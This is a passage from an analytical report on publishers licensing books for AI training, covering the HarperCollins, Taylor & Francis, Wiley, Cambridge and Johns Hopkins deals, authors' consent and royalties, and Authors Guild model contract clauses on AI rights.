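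The two reactions differed partly because individual authors were judging a payment for one book, while the organisations were trying to replace unpaid copying with paid licences. Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly that the Guild wanted AI use to fall under licensing instead of fair use. Licences can help it achieve this in court, because US judges deciding fair use consider, among other factors, harm to the market for a work. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees as harm, since publishers already had a working system for collecting them. Every AI licence therefore gives authors some evidence of a comparable market.

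The two sides are now arguing over that evidence before Stein. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content providers and AI companies. They state that Microsoft and OpenAI have both signed such agreements, although the details are redacted in the public version. They also put the industry's spending on books at well over $1 billion, but that total includes compensation for past copying, and the Anthropic settlement alone would account for it.

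Microsoft replies that such deals are "isolated" and that a company may pay just to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit. It adds that there is no settled way to value a piece of training data, and that authors have no legal right to a market in training licences, as two federal judges in California have held. If Bloomberg is right about the buyer, Microsoft paid $5,000 a book and now denies that payments like this establish a market. That is consistent, because a buyer can pay to avoid a lawsuit without conceding that it had to pay.

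### Consent and precedent

In the Guild's view, HarperCollins accepted that its original contracts did not cover AI training when it sought authorisation through a separate agreement. HarperCollins said publicly that it respected its authors' "various views" and gave them a choice, but it did not say who held the AI training rights. A publisher unsure of its contracts might also ask for consent as a precaution, and HarperCollins had already needed a judge to interpret George's contract. It had also promised to ask, telling The Bookseller in the summer of 2024 that authors could choose whether to take part in any such deal.

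The practical effect for authors was the same, since refusing kept their books out of the deal. The addendum also left the rest of their contracts unchanged. Agents confirmed to Publishers Weekly that it did not create a general AI licensing right, and Rasenberger said HarperCollins agreed the deal was a "one off" that set no precedent.

That assurance matters because an early e-book royalty rate quickly became the industry standard, as the Association of American Literary Agents reminded its members. The association asked them to consider what a publisher deserves for administering a right it does not own. HarperCollins's agreement can stop the company from citing the equal split as an established term, but it cannot stop other publishers from copying the split. The Bookseller's editor, Philip Jones, expected the rest of the industry to follow the first mover's pattern.

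### Two years later

Other large trade publishers have been slow to follow. In November 2024, Simon & Schuster told Publishers Weekly that it was not in talks to license books for training, Hachette said it had licensed none, Penguin Random House had nothing to share, and Macmillan did not respond. The magazine's September 2026 survey, as Slashdot quotes it, still gave HarperCollins as the example among the five largest publishers.

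The best evidence of how many authors accepted is still the email to Kibblesmith, which gave the number as "several hundred" and came from people seeking his agreement. The Guild described thousands of requests, so that number would mean only a minority had accepted by then, although many authors had probably not yet received the offer or replied.

Neither company has announced a renewal. If the three-year term began around the time of the offers, it will end in late 2027. Stein may have ruled on fair use by then, and a decision for OpenAI and Microsoft would remove much of the reason to pay for a second term.

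## Wiley and Taylor and Francis: licensing without asking authors

In 2024, the academic publishers Taylor & Francis and Wiley sold AI developers access to large parts of their lists without asking authors. HarperCollins, which licensed books later that year, asked its authors first. Taylor & Francis, which owns the Routledge and CRC Press imprints, belongs to the British company Informa. Wiley is a US publisher of journals, textbooks and professional books. Neither Taylor & Francis nor Wiley needed a signature from authors who had assigned their copyright or granted a broad enough licence.

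### The Microsoft agreement

Informa announced the first Taylor & Francis deal in May 2024, in a trading update for investors. The update, reproduced in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance*, describes a partnership with Microsoft running from 2024 to 2027. Morningstar's *Informa beefs up buyback as sees top end sales and profits* reports that Microsoft got non-exclusive access to "advanced learning content and data". Advanced Learning is Informa's name for its book business. Microsoft agreed to pay more than $10 million at the start and an undisclosed recurring fee from 2025 to 2027.

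Few academics read trading updates, and the news spread in July, when Ruth Clemens, a Taylor & Francis author who lectures in English literature at Leiden University, raised it on X, according to the Australian Society of Authors. Clemens told Times Higher Education that publishers "seem to have deliberately kept quiet about it". Peter Dalsgaard, a professor of information studies at Aarhus University, had published articles and a book chapter with the company but had heard nothing from it about the deal. In *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI*, published by the Aarhus university newspaper Omnibus, Dalsgaard called the deal a major breach of trust and considered dropping the publisher.

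On 24 July, soon after the complaints, Informa (2024) disclosed a second AI partner, which it has not named, and raised its forecast of AI revenue for the year to more than $75 million. Most of this paid for access to older content, and smaller annual fees would cover new work over the next three years.

An analyst asked that day whether the deals covered books or journals, and how much of the backlist they included. Chief executive Stephen Carter replied that the contracts were private but covered both old and new titles, according to the transcript of Informa's *Half Year Results 2024* (2024). Eight months later, Informa reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* that the agreements had largely concerned books. Dalsgaard's articles may therefore never have gone to Microsoft, but in July 2024 he had no way to find out.

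### What the sales brought in

At the exchange rate of the time, $75 million was about £58 million, or 8 per cent of Taylor & Francis's 2024 revenue of £698.2 million. Informa classed the money as non-recurring, and Informa (2026) reported that one-off data revenue fell below the 2024 level the following year. Taylor & Francis's total revenue fell to £670.8 million, although sales grew by 3.6 per cent on Informa's underlying measure, which excludes the one-off contracts.

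Taylor & Francis signed no new one-off data contracts in the first half of 2026. Informa reported that the publisher's adjusted operating profit fell by 15 per cent, to £94.1 million, compared with a period in 2025 that had included a large contract of this kind. Taylor & Francis is still talking to AI companies and to businesses in other industries that want specialist content for their own systems. Carter had warned investors in 2024 that the market looked "a bit" frothy and that developers might not keep spending at the same rate.

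Wiley's AI revenue has risen each year. Its first large sale, for access to previously published academic and professional books, brought in $23 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. In August 2024 the company told The Bookseller to expect another $21 million in the financial year ending April 2025. It earned $40 million that year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). In the year to April 2026 it earned $49 million from AI, just under 3 per cent of its revenue, and its AI total since the first deal passed $110 million, according to its results release, *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026).

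Wiley's AI licensing revenue is less steady than the annual totals suggest. One new licence brought in $9 million in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year and another $9 million in the next quarter, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. Wiley still expected total sales to fall in the later quarter, because AI projects a year earlier had brought in $17 million more than it could count on repeating.

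### Wiley's move from training to retrieval

A training sale is hard to repeat, because a developer that has copied a backlist needs only the new titles. The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog, reported that Wiley's early deals licensed books for a limited time, and that the books were typically at least three years old. Wiley has since looked for customers that need its content continuously. It has signed partnerships with IQVIA, which sells data and services to drug companies, and OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for doctors. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Wiley (NYSE: WLY) Posts Record Margins on AI and Research Growth*, Wiley also has an agreement with Anthropic to bring peer-reviewed content into Claude, and it has 19 corporate subscribers in fields such as engineering and finance.

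Continuing access gives the publisher steadier income. In its 2026 release, Wiley attributes part of the fall in textbook and professional book revenue to lower AI licensing, and part of the growth in journal revenue to higher AI licensing, but gives no amounts for either. If the shift continues, more of the licensing money will come from journal articles, whose authors usually receive no royalties. Some may go to the learned societies that own many journals.

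Wiley is also buying more content to license. It acquired Emerald Publishing after the 2026 financial year ended and told investors that the purchase strengthened its position in "the AI economy".

### From the publisher's account to the author's

Both publishers promise to pay book authors. Wiley told The Bookseller that authors would be paid on their "contractual terms" (*Wiley set to earn $44m from AI rights deals*). Taylor & Francis said its authors were entitled to royalties under their contracts. Neither statement gives the percentage or the clause that applies.

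An academic book contract typically has two clauses that might cover AI licensing income. One gives the author a royalty on sales, including e-books, of perhaps 10 per cent of what the publisher receives. The other splits income from subsidiary rights between author and publisher, often equally. George's dispute with HarperCollins involved a similar distinction, between the publisher's own e-book and one licensed to another company. The subsidiary rights clause seems the better fit, because an AI developer is not a reader buying a copy. But a publisher could also compare the deal to selling a library access to a whole e-book collection, in which case the lower royalty rate would apply. Informa reports its data access revenue under "pay-to-read", the same heading as its subscriptions and book sales. That accounting category doesn't settle what a contract means, but it is closer to the library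 comparison.

Informa's finance director, Gareth Wright, told investors he expected about 70 to 75 per cent of the AI revenue to become profit. That left 25 to 30 per cent for royalties, legal fees and file preparation, or about $19 million to $22.5 million on revenue of $75 million. Taylor & Francis therefore cannot have been paying authors half of the income across the list. It may have paid half on some books if it paid little or nothing on others, such as edited collections whose contributors have no royalty.

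Informa planned to reinvest up to a third of the profit, or about $18 million, in technology, open-access publishing and AI products. That is nearly as much as the revenue that remained after profit to pay authors and cover all other costs of the deals.

Documented payments to individual authors are hard to find. The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* (2024) reported that Taylor & Francis authors complained in July 2024 that they were receiving no extra royalties. The complaint came only two months after the Microsoft announcement, and academic publishers commonly send royalty statements once or twice a year, so it does not show that the company later failed to pay.

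### An example

Taylor & Francis has more than 200,000 book titles. If all $75 million was for books, the deals covered every title, and the company divided the money equally, each book's fee would be about $375. An author's share of that fee would depend partly on whether the book had co-authors or an unearned advance.

The assumption about coverage is probably the weakest, because Carter said the two contracts covered different areas of content. The last column of the table shows the result if the developers licensed only a quarter of the list.

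| Author's share | All 200,000 titles | 50,000 titles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $37.50 | $150 |
| 30 per cent | $112.50 | $450 |
| 50 per cent | $187.50 | $750 |
| 80 per cent | $300 | $1,200 |

Thirty per cent is the highest average share consistent with Wright's profit figure. At that rate, a licensed book would earn its author between $112.50 and $450, compared with $2,500 from HarperCollins. Dividing the money by length or past sales would leave a short monograph with less than the table shows.

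The comparison with HarperCollins is not quite fair to Taylor & Francis, because Microsoft seems to have paid HarperCollins for a small, selected set of books. At $5,000 a title, $75 million would have paid for 15,000 books, less than a tenth of the Taylor & Francis list.

### The argument over consent

Authors object to not being told about the deals, to being unable to opt out and to how the money is divided. In *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024), published by the US-based Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA), an author with three Routledge books described writing to the publisher after learning of the deals from another source. An editor replied that licensing was "a fundamental aspect of a publisher's role" and that standard contracts did not let authors opt out of particular uses. The author doubted that "chewing my work up and spitting it out in bits" would contribute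 anything to scholarship.

Wiley refused opt-outs on similar grounds. The New Publishing Standard quotes a company spokesperson comparing AI licences with "any commercial arrangement for the use of Wiley-published content". Academic publishers don't ask an author before adding a book to a library package or selling a translation, and many authors would find it annoying to be asked. But these arrangements bring the book more readers, which is largely why academics publish, since few earn much from royalties. A training licence brings no readers and, unless the model cites its sources, no citations.

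The publishers also argue that licensing is better than refusing. Carter told investors that it was better to take part than to shut developers out, and that developers wanted accurate specialist material instead of whatever they could scrape from the web. If courts allow developers to buy one copy of each book and scan it, an author whose publisher refuses to license may earn a single ordinary royalty. Licences can also impose conditions. Taylor & Francis says its agreement limits how much text Microsoft's systems may reproduce word for word.

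This is a good argument for making a deal, but it doesn't explain why the publisher couldn't ask first. Cost is the better explanation. If tracing and writing to an author cost $40 a title, doing so for 200,000 books would cost $8 million. That would have taken most of Microsoft's first payment, but only about a tenth of $75 million. Asking would also have left the publisher with fewer books to license, since some authors would refuse and many would never answer. Presses with smaller lists, such as Cambridge and Johns Hopkins, did ask.

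The two sides disagree about who created the value. An investor asked Carter whether Informa was giving up the chance to build something itself with the content. Carter saw no reason to turn down revenue now, because "shareholders have in a way paid for those assets". *Academic publishers and AI*, an opinion piece in The Bookseller, takes the authors' side. It argues that developers want the authors' words, and that a publisher licensing in bulk does less than an ordinary agent and should keep no more than 20 per cent.

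Both positions leave something out. Publishers pay for editing, peer review systems and clean digital files, and a developer pays for the convenience of buying a large specialist collection from one seller. But universities and public funders paid for most of the research, and unpaid academics reviewed it. An 80 per cent share would also change little for the average author in the example, who would receive $300. Taylor & Francis would have lost far more, keeping only $15 million of the $75 million before costs.

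### Why authors have little legal recourse

A publisher that owns the copyright does not infringe it by licensing it. US law lets authors who assigned their copyright in return for royalties sue outsiders who infringe it, but a developer with the owner's permission is not infringing. That leaves the author with a claim under the contract. If the contract has no clause on consent, the author can enforce only payment, by challenging the royalty rate or asking to audit the accounts. With $37.50 or even $750 at stake, a lawyer's first letter would cost more than the author could win.

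Authors who kept their copyright and granted an exclusive licence have a better case. They need an opt-out only from uses they have already licensed, so the Routledge editor's point that contracts contain no opt-out does not defeat their claim. As in the e-book cases, the first question is whether the contract's wording covers AI training. The claim would be just as expensive to bring, though, and authors might struggle to sue as a group if their contracts differ.

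The Copyright Act lets US authors cancel copyright assignments signed since 1978 and recover their rights. For a book, they can usually do this 35 years after publication if they give at least two years' notice. A scholar whose monograph appeared in 1990 could have recovered the US rights in 2025. The rule excludes works made for hire, which can include commissioned textbooks, and it comes too late for a book that a developer has already used.

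An assigned copyright also moves with the company that owns it. In October 2026 Informa announced that it would separate Taylor & Francis from its events business. *Separation* (2026), by the publishing consultancy Clarke & Esposito, suggests that Taylor & Francis could be worth more than $3 billion and that a private equity firm might buy it. A new owner would take over the right to license the books, and authors would have no more say in the sale than they had in the deal with Microsoft.

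### Pressure outside the courts

In response to the protests of July 2024, Taylor & Francis told The Bookseller about its limits on word-for-word text and its commitment to royalties (*Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*). A week later, Informa promised "additional royalties for authors" in its results. The protests did not lead to an opt-out, and in August, after weeks of bad publicity for its competitor, Wiley confirmed that authors could not withdraw their books.

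Authors' strongest threat is to publish elsewhere, as Dalsgaard considered doing, but there is little sign that many have. Wiley reported record journal submissions in its 2026 financial year, and submissions to Taylor & Francis's open-access journals rose by more than 20 per cent in 2025. Those figures don't cover book proposals, where a boycott might be easier, and submissions might have been higher without the deals. But academics need to publish in journals that hiring and promotion committees recognise, and the large publishers own many of them. A researcher who withdraws an article in protest gives up a valuable publication, while the publisher has other submissions to choose from.

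Universities may be better placed to apply pressure because they can act before their staff sign. Because of the University of Sheffield's copyright policy, a publisher that wants new AI terms has to ask the academics there. The university suggests that its authors find out what share the publisher keeps and whether they can negotiate a better split. Such measures protect future books far more than old ones, since a university cannot recover rights that its staff have already assigned.

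## Cambridge, Johns Hopkins, Bloomsbury and Black Inc.: four ways of asking authors

Cambridge University Press, Johns Hopkins University Press, Bloomsbury and the Australian publisher Black Inc. all wrote to their authors about AI licensing in 2024 or 2025, which Taylor & Francis and Wiley had not done. HarperCollins had shown its authors a finished deal at a fixed price, but these four asked about deals that they had not yet signed or whose buyers they did not name. They differed mainly in how they treated authors who never replied.

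### Cambridge: no signature, no licence

Cambridge began writing to authors in May 2024, the month Informa announced its Microsoft agreement. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports reproduces the email, which a law professor had passed on, in *Cambridge University Press now asking authors whether they want to license* (2024). Cambridge explained that AI companies had started asking for licences and that authors would soon receive a contract addendum for each book to sign online.

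Besides training, the permission let Cambridge place a book in "banks of authoritative content" that AI tools would use indefinitely to check their answers, which is close to retrieval. Authors would receive a 20 per cent royalty. Cambridge named no licensee and set no deadline, and it promised to leave out any book whose author did not sign. It warned, however, that an excluded book might be harder to license to its existing distributors if they adopted AI later. An academic who only wanted to keep a book out of chatbots might therefore find it in fewer library databases.

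Cambridge thought it could have gone ahead without asking authors. Ben Denne, its director of publishing for academic books, discussed the scheme in March 2025 with the Authors Alliance, a US organisation for authors who write for the public benefit. He said the clause on derivative works in Cambridge's contracts "technically does cover us", but that nobody who signed them had known the technology was coming. In Cambridge University Press' *Uncharted territory*, he also argued that AI deals differ from ordinary sublicensing because the buyer's system can generate new content.

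The 20 per cent applies to Cambridge's net revenue from a deal. For a training licence, Cambridge divides the fee across the titles and pays each author 20 per cent of their book's share. If a developer paid $5 million for 20,000 titles, each title would earn $250, of which its author would receive $50. For a retrieval licence, Cambridge would divide the money in proportion to how often the AI system used each book, if the licensee could supply usage figures.

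Denne expected most training licences to last two to five years. The developer would then destroy its copy of the books but keep the models it had already trained, and Denne thought it would be insincere to make this sound better than it was. Cambridge was arranging to let authors who had declined opt in later, though it could not guarantee the same deals would still be available.

### Johns Hopkins: silence as agreement

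Johns Hopkins Press treated authors as having agreed unless they opted out. It emailed them in late July 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August, according to Somers (2025), in *Johns Hopkins Press Will License Its Books to Train AI*. The press did not name the buyers but described them as general AI companies and companies with specialised systems, including retrieval.

The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reported that authors could expect less than $100 per title for each licence. The press has a backlist of about 3,000 titles, so a licence covering all of them would pay its authors less than $300,000 in total. The executive director, Barbara Kline Pope, told authors that the combined revenue would be "meaningful" for the press and that the contracts would stop licensees from generating competing content. Pope also feared that the large developers already had the books from pirate sites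 and that time to make deals was running out.

Accounts of the press's finances differ. Somers reported that the press hoped the revenue would help fill gaps left by federal cuts to university funding. Pope told Inside Higher Ed that the press did not share the university's financial difficulties, but in the email she predicted that the higher education market would shrink.

Authors who wanted to refuse had to sign an addendum accepting that their work "may suffer" because "Hopkins Press will not exercise AI Rights in respect to the work". This reads as if the press already held the AI rights, since a publisher can only decline to exercise a right it has. An author who believed the original contract had never granted those rights would have to sign a document suggesting that it had. A letter reserving the rights would have been safer for that author, but the press had not offered that option.

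### Bloomsbury and Black Inc.: signing before a deal

Bloomsbury, a British publisher of general and academic books, approached its authors about a week after Johns Hopkins. *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that the publisher invited authors with academic and professional backlist titles to opt in at a 20 per cent royalty. Bloomsbury had not completed a deal with any technology company. A spokesperson said it was seeking consent "in tandem with exploring various licensing opportunities", so that authors who had agreed could benefit from any deal it signed.

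Black Inc., an independent publisher in Melbourne, gave its authors the least time. In early 2025 it sent them an addendum and wanted it back by Wednesday of the following week, according to Holloway, in *Publishers Face Backlash Over AI Rights in Author Contracts*. Authors who signed would receive half of net receipts. The addendum would let Black Inc. copy, alter and profit from their books in developing "any software program", according to ArtsHub's *Industry shocked after Black Inc Books asks writers to consent to AI*. It listed training and generative AI only as examples, so the grant was much broader than a training licence.

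A spokesperson said Black Inc. would negotiate with "reputable" AI companies but did not name any. The University of Wollongong's *Why should writers help AI learn how to do their job* quotes the novelist Laura Jean McKay's reaction: "I feel like we're being asked to sign our own death warrant." The Australian Society of Authors welcomed the opt-in but called a blanket permission for all future licences unnecessary and unfair. It wanted authors to approve each licence separately, or at least be told about it, and to receive 75 per cent of the income.

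| | Cambridge | Johns Hopkins | Bloomsbury | Black Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | May 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Early 2025 |
| If the author is silent | Book stays out | Book goes in | Book stays out | Book stays out |
| Time to decide | No deadline | About a month | Not public | Days |
| Author's payment | 20% of net revenue | Under $100 per licence | 20% royalty | 50% of net receipts |
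| Buyer named | No | No | No deal yet | No |
| Changing one's mind | Can opt in later | Can opt out until the deadline | Not public | Not public |

Of the four publishers, Black Inc. offered authors the highest percentage, and Cambridge was the most patient in asking them. Cambridge and Bloomsbury pay authors 20 per cent and keep 80 per cent, almost exactly the reverse of the split the Authors Guild recommends.

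### Take-up and later deals

Cambridge is the only one of the four known to have published anything about take-up. In October 2024 its managing director, Mandy Hill, said that it was contacting 20,000 authors and that only a small minority had declined, according to The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors for AI licensing*. By January 2025 it had reached about 17,000, most of whom had opted in. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* records that the total later passed 40,000, again with a majority in favour, and that Cambridge signed a "significant revenue-generating deal" for a subset of its publishing. Cambridge did not name that customer either.

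"Majority" could mean 51 per cent or 90 per cent. Hill's remark suggests that most of the authors who did not opt in had not answered. HarperCollins's early figure of several hundred acceptances is just as hard to turn into a rate.

To ask its authors, Cambridge needed a new workflow and a team to handle the addenda and authors' questions. Hill called asking "a huge extra investment", expected deals to take longer, and said she understood why other publishers had not done it. Still, Cambridge reached more than 40,000 authors, which weakens the claim that a big academic publisher cannot ask.

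Johns Hopkins and Bloomsbury have since joined Expert Intelligence, Google's service for questioning e-books. Cader (2026), in *Google Launches Licensed Version of Applying AI to Individual eBooks*, reported its launch on 27 August 2026. Google plans to extend the service from Gemini Notebook to the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search (*Expert Intelligence*). De Gruyter Brill, another academic publisher in the scheme, uses the same default as Cambridge for its own AI addendum. It tells authors in *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* that it will leave out their work if they do not sign.

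In November 2026 Cambridge, Johns Hopkins and Princeton University Press announced Meridian, a project with the technology company Cashmere to connect library collections with researchers' AI tools (Cashmere, 2026). Cambridge and Johns Hopkins joined the same project after asking their authors in opposite ways. Black Inc. is not known to have announced a licensee.

### What authors say they want

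MIT Press asked for its authors' opinions before making any deal. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books* reports that the press emailed them on 7 November 2024, after AI companies had approached it. The survey went to about 6,000 book authors, and more than 850 sent written answers. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) sorts these answers into categories and reports the results.

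Half of the respondents supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, chiefly payment and reliable attribution. About 10 per cent were undecided. Another 3 per cent accepted training without consent, payment or attribution, and 3 per cent accepted it if the author received credit. The remaining third or so presumably includes the authors who wrote "HELL NO" and "Absolutely not!". Brand and colleagues describe a "clear majority" in favour of well-designed partnerships, but the favourable categories add up to only 56 per cent, even counting the authors who did not require consent.

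The authors disagreed about price. Some expected pennies, some wanted at least as much as their advance, and some suggested hundreds of thousands of dollars a book. Several wanted the press to benefit, since university presses are short of money. Only 14 per cent of the authors replied, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so the results describe engaged authors better than the press's authors as a whole.

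The largest survey covers British writers of all kinds. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects photocopying and similar fees for writers, received 13,574 responses from its members. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 per cent did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. Of those who knew that their work had been used, only 7 per cent had given permission. Authors were not necessarily opposed to training if they gave permission (91 per cent), were paid fairly (96 per cent) and were credited (87 per cent). In the United States, more than 2,400 writers answered a similar survey, and the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* reports almost universal agreement that authors should control the use of their work and be paid for it.

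Authors who want to be asked may still say no, and fiction writers seem much less willing to agree than academics. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that most would rather refuse altogether, because their objections went beyond money. Academics usually have a salary and want citations, while novelists may see the model as a competitor. A publisher that finds few objections among its monograph authors can't assume the same of its novelists.

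### Agreeing to an unknown buyer

Research ethics sets a demanding standard for consent. Participants must know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse and be able to withdraw. *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction for testing how well software judges the similarity of long stories, applied this standard to text. Its researchers wrote to each author individually, explained the project and how they would use the stories, and let authors ask questions or withdraw at any time. A university ethics board approved the process.

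None of the four publishers met that standard. Cambridge came closest because it explained the likely uses and the principles it would bargain for, such as limits on reproducing text and a requirement to cite the work. But in 2024 these were negotiating aims rather than contract terms, so authors who signed had to trust Cambridge to secure them.

Cambridge has since held firm in its negotiations on at least one principle, attribution. Denne called it a "red line" and said that Cambridge had told potential partners so when they thought it impossible. It is less clear what attribution means for a trained model. Brand and colleagues point out that ordinary training makes it difficult because the output does not link back to particular sources, while a retrieval system can cite the book it has just looked up. Denne's standard was that a system should credit direct quotations and anything that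 would count as plagiarism without AI. Authors who signed because they were promised citation might be disappointed if Cambridge's main deal turns out to be for training.

Collecting permissions first helps a publisher negotiate faster, because a developer wants to know which books it can have. Asking separately about every licence would mean writing to tens of thousands of people each time, for perhaps $50 each. The Australian society's weaker proposal, a right to be told about each deal, would cost far less. If authors could also withdraw before the deal began, they could judge the buyer without the publisher having to collect thousands of new signatures.

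Brand and colleagues recommend short licences that the two sides renegotiate at fixed points, for example every two years. A publisher could ask its authors again at each renewal. This would protect authors less under a training licence, because the developer keeps the models it has already trained. *FicSim*'s researchers could promise to let authors withdraw because they could delete a story from the dataset.

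Authors also have to be free to refuse, and the Australian Society of Authors doubted that Black Inc.'s authors felt free to. It thought some might worry that refusing would damage their relationship with their publisher at a time when independent publishing was in trouble. The deadline of a few days added to the pressure because it left little time to get legal advice or find out what other authors were doing.

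### When silence counts as yes

An invented example shows how much the default matters. A press writes to 1,000 authors, each with one book. Five hundred agree, 50 object and 450 never reply. The press can license 500 books under an opt-in and 950 under an opt-out.

The case for the opt-out depends on who the silent authors are. Suppose that nine in ten of the 450 would have agreed if someone had reached them by phone. The opt-in then leaves out 405 willing authors, while the opt-out includes 45 unwilling ones. If the press only wants to follow the wishes of as many authors as possible, it should choose the opt-out. Cambridge's experience, with few refusals and a majority in favour, suggests that these numbers are plausible for academic books.

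But the two mistakes are not equally serious. A willing author who misses the letter loses perhaps $100 and may be able to join a later deal. An unwilling author who misses it cannot get the book out of an already trained model. The opt-out would be fairer only if the second mistake were very rare or the author's objection very mild. Johns Hopkins sent its email at the end of July, when many academics are travelling. Brand and colleagues recommend opt-ins for book deals, and warn that an opt-out can amount to no consent if people struggle to find it or to confirm that it worked. Only one in seven MIT Press authors had answered the press's survey.

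Silence also does not normally count as accepting an offer in contract law, and US copyright law requires a signed document to transfer exclusive rights. If a Johns Hopkins contract already allowed the press to license the work for AI training, the opt-out gave the author a choice that the press did not have to offer. If the contract did not, an unanswered email is a weak basis for claiming that right.

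In 2011, federal judge Denny Chin rejected a settlement that relied on a much larger opt-out. Google had scanned millions of library books without permission, and its settlement with the Authors Guild and publishers would have let it sell many of them unless the copyright owners objected. Saez (2011) reported in *Google, Authors, Will Need To Rethink Digital Book Settlement* that Chin said an opt-in would meet many of the objections and urged the parties to consider one. Johns Hopkins has a better case than Google had, since it has a contract with every author and presumably an address for most of them.

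The Authors Guild, which had negotiated that settlement, now wants publishers to ask authors first. For deals already signed, *AG Demands Prior Consent for AI Use of Academic and News Content* calls on publishers only to offer authors either an opt-out or compensation.

Cambridge has opposed opt-outs in public policy too. It warned the British government against a rule that would let technology companies copy protected work unless the owner objected, and Research Information's *Cambridge urges licensing safeguards for training LLMs* reports similar submissions to the European Union and India. Cambridge has a commercial interest, because such a rule would leave it with less to sell, but its position is consistent with how it treated its own authors. This is easier to defend than demanding that AI companies ask permission while treating authors' silence as consent.

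### Co-authors, contributors and heirs

Cambridge licenses a co-authored book only if every author with a contract signs. Denne said that "quite a sizable number" of books were stuck because some of their authors had opted in and others had not. This is likely even when most authors are willing. If each author has a 70 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others, Cambridge can license 70 per cent of its single-author books, 49 per cent of those with two authors and 34 per cent of those with three.

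This rule lets one author block the others by refusing or not replying. The alternative is worse for an author who objects, because a developer cannot train on half of a jointly written chapter. In Britain, a co-owner of a copyright needs the other owners' agreement to license the work, whereas in the United States one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone and share the proceeds.

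For edited volumes, Cambridge asks only the editors and treats their signature as covering the contributors. Denne said that contributors typically receive no royalties and that contacting them all would be impossible. But Cambridge's email listed permission "from all rightsholders" among its principles. Contributors who assigned their copyright are no longer rightsholders, but others may be, and an editor does not ordinarily own chapters written by other people. Contributors will not be paid for a deal and are the authors most likely to learn of it from the news.

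Journal authors have even less say. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) could have joined AI deals that JSTOR, the digital archive of academic journals, was negotiating for the publications it holds. JSTOR proposed to give publications 60 percent of the revenue and keep 40 percent. AAUP's *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing* explains that the association could have excluded whole issues but not individual authors, and that it declined partly for this reason. It had about 39 million words in the archive and thought that a small publisher selling alone might get a thousandth of a penny a word. At that price all its words would bring in $390, so the refusal cost the association little.

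When an author has died, Cambridge includes the book only if the heirs sign, while Johns Hopkins includes it unless the heirs learn of the deadline and object, which they can hardly do if the email went to a closed university account. The opt-in is again the more cautious choice, but it has a drawback for scholarship because, as a reader commenting on Leiter Reports pointed out, selective permission would skew the texts from which models learn. Older books would be affected most, because their authors are the hardest to find.

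The team that built SHARE, a language model for the social sciences and humanities, concluded that asking every author was unfeasible at the scale it needed. *SHARE* (2026) reports that the developers instead talked to authors and editors, and heard many complaints about commercial companies exploiting scholars. They decided against a permissive licence for the model and forbade others to train new models on its output, so that companies could not get around the restrictions. These conditions address the concern about commercial exploitation, but they do not let individual authors keep their books out of the training data.

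## Contract clauses on AI use

The letters from Cambridge, Johns Hopkins and the others went to authors whose contracts did not mention AI. For a new book, author and publisher can agree on AI use before they sign. The Authors Guild wrote its first model clause for this purpose in 2023, banning AI training without the author's permission. It soon added clauses on AI translation, audiobook narration and cover art, as Publishers Weekly reported. The Guild's May 2026 revision also lists AI uses that an author can choose to license, with a suggested split for each. Authors and agents can add any of these clauses to a new contract or use them to amend an old one, but publishers do not have to accept them. The Guild acknowledges that most trade publishers have yet to decide how they will handle AI rights.

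### Reserving all AI rights

The basic clause leaves generative AI rights with the author unless the contract expressly grants them. The publisher may not use the book to train a generative model or to produce a model's output, or license anyone else to do so. Because the clause names AI training, a court has much less to interpret than it did with the general reservation in George's contract, which Buchwald treated as a truism.

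The clause begins "For avoidance of doubt", which helps authors with older books. Suppose an author's 2026 contract reserves AI rights and their 2015 contract does not mention them. A publisher could argue that the author would only need to reserve those rights in 2026 if they had granted them in 2015. The Guild used similar reasoning against Random House over the e-book clause of 1994. The opening words present the reservation as a clarification, which weakens the publisher's argument.

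The reservation covers only generative AI, so a publisher could still claim the right to license the book for training software that sorts or searches documents. It also gives way to any right the contract expressly grants elsewhere, and a publisher might argue that a broad electronic rights clause is such a grant. An author can prevent this argument by adding that the AI clause overrides the rest of the contract. Authors who assign their whole copyright need different wording, and the Guild advises them to expressly reserve each AI right they want to keep.

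However well drafted, a clause reserving AI rights to the author binds only the publisher, not a developer that buys a copy of the book and relies on fair use.

### The publisher's internal tools

The reservation has an exception that lets the publisher use AI tools without the author's consent in its normal internal operations, such as marketing, advertising and making the book easier to find in searches. The Guild tells authors that they will probably have to accept the exception and should keep it narrow.

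The exception's wording is fairly broad, although the Authors Guild called it narrow when it announced the clauses. Its examples follow the phrase "including but not limited to", and it applies to the whole reservation, including the ban on training. A publisher that fine-tuned its own model on its authors' books to write jacket copy could argue that the model was an internal tool. Publishers Weekly, as quoted by Slashdot, reports that each of the five largest US publishers is developing its own AI systems, so the question may well come up. An author could rule out such training by adding that internal tools may process the book but not train on it.

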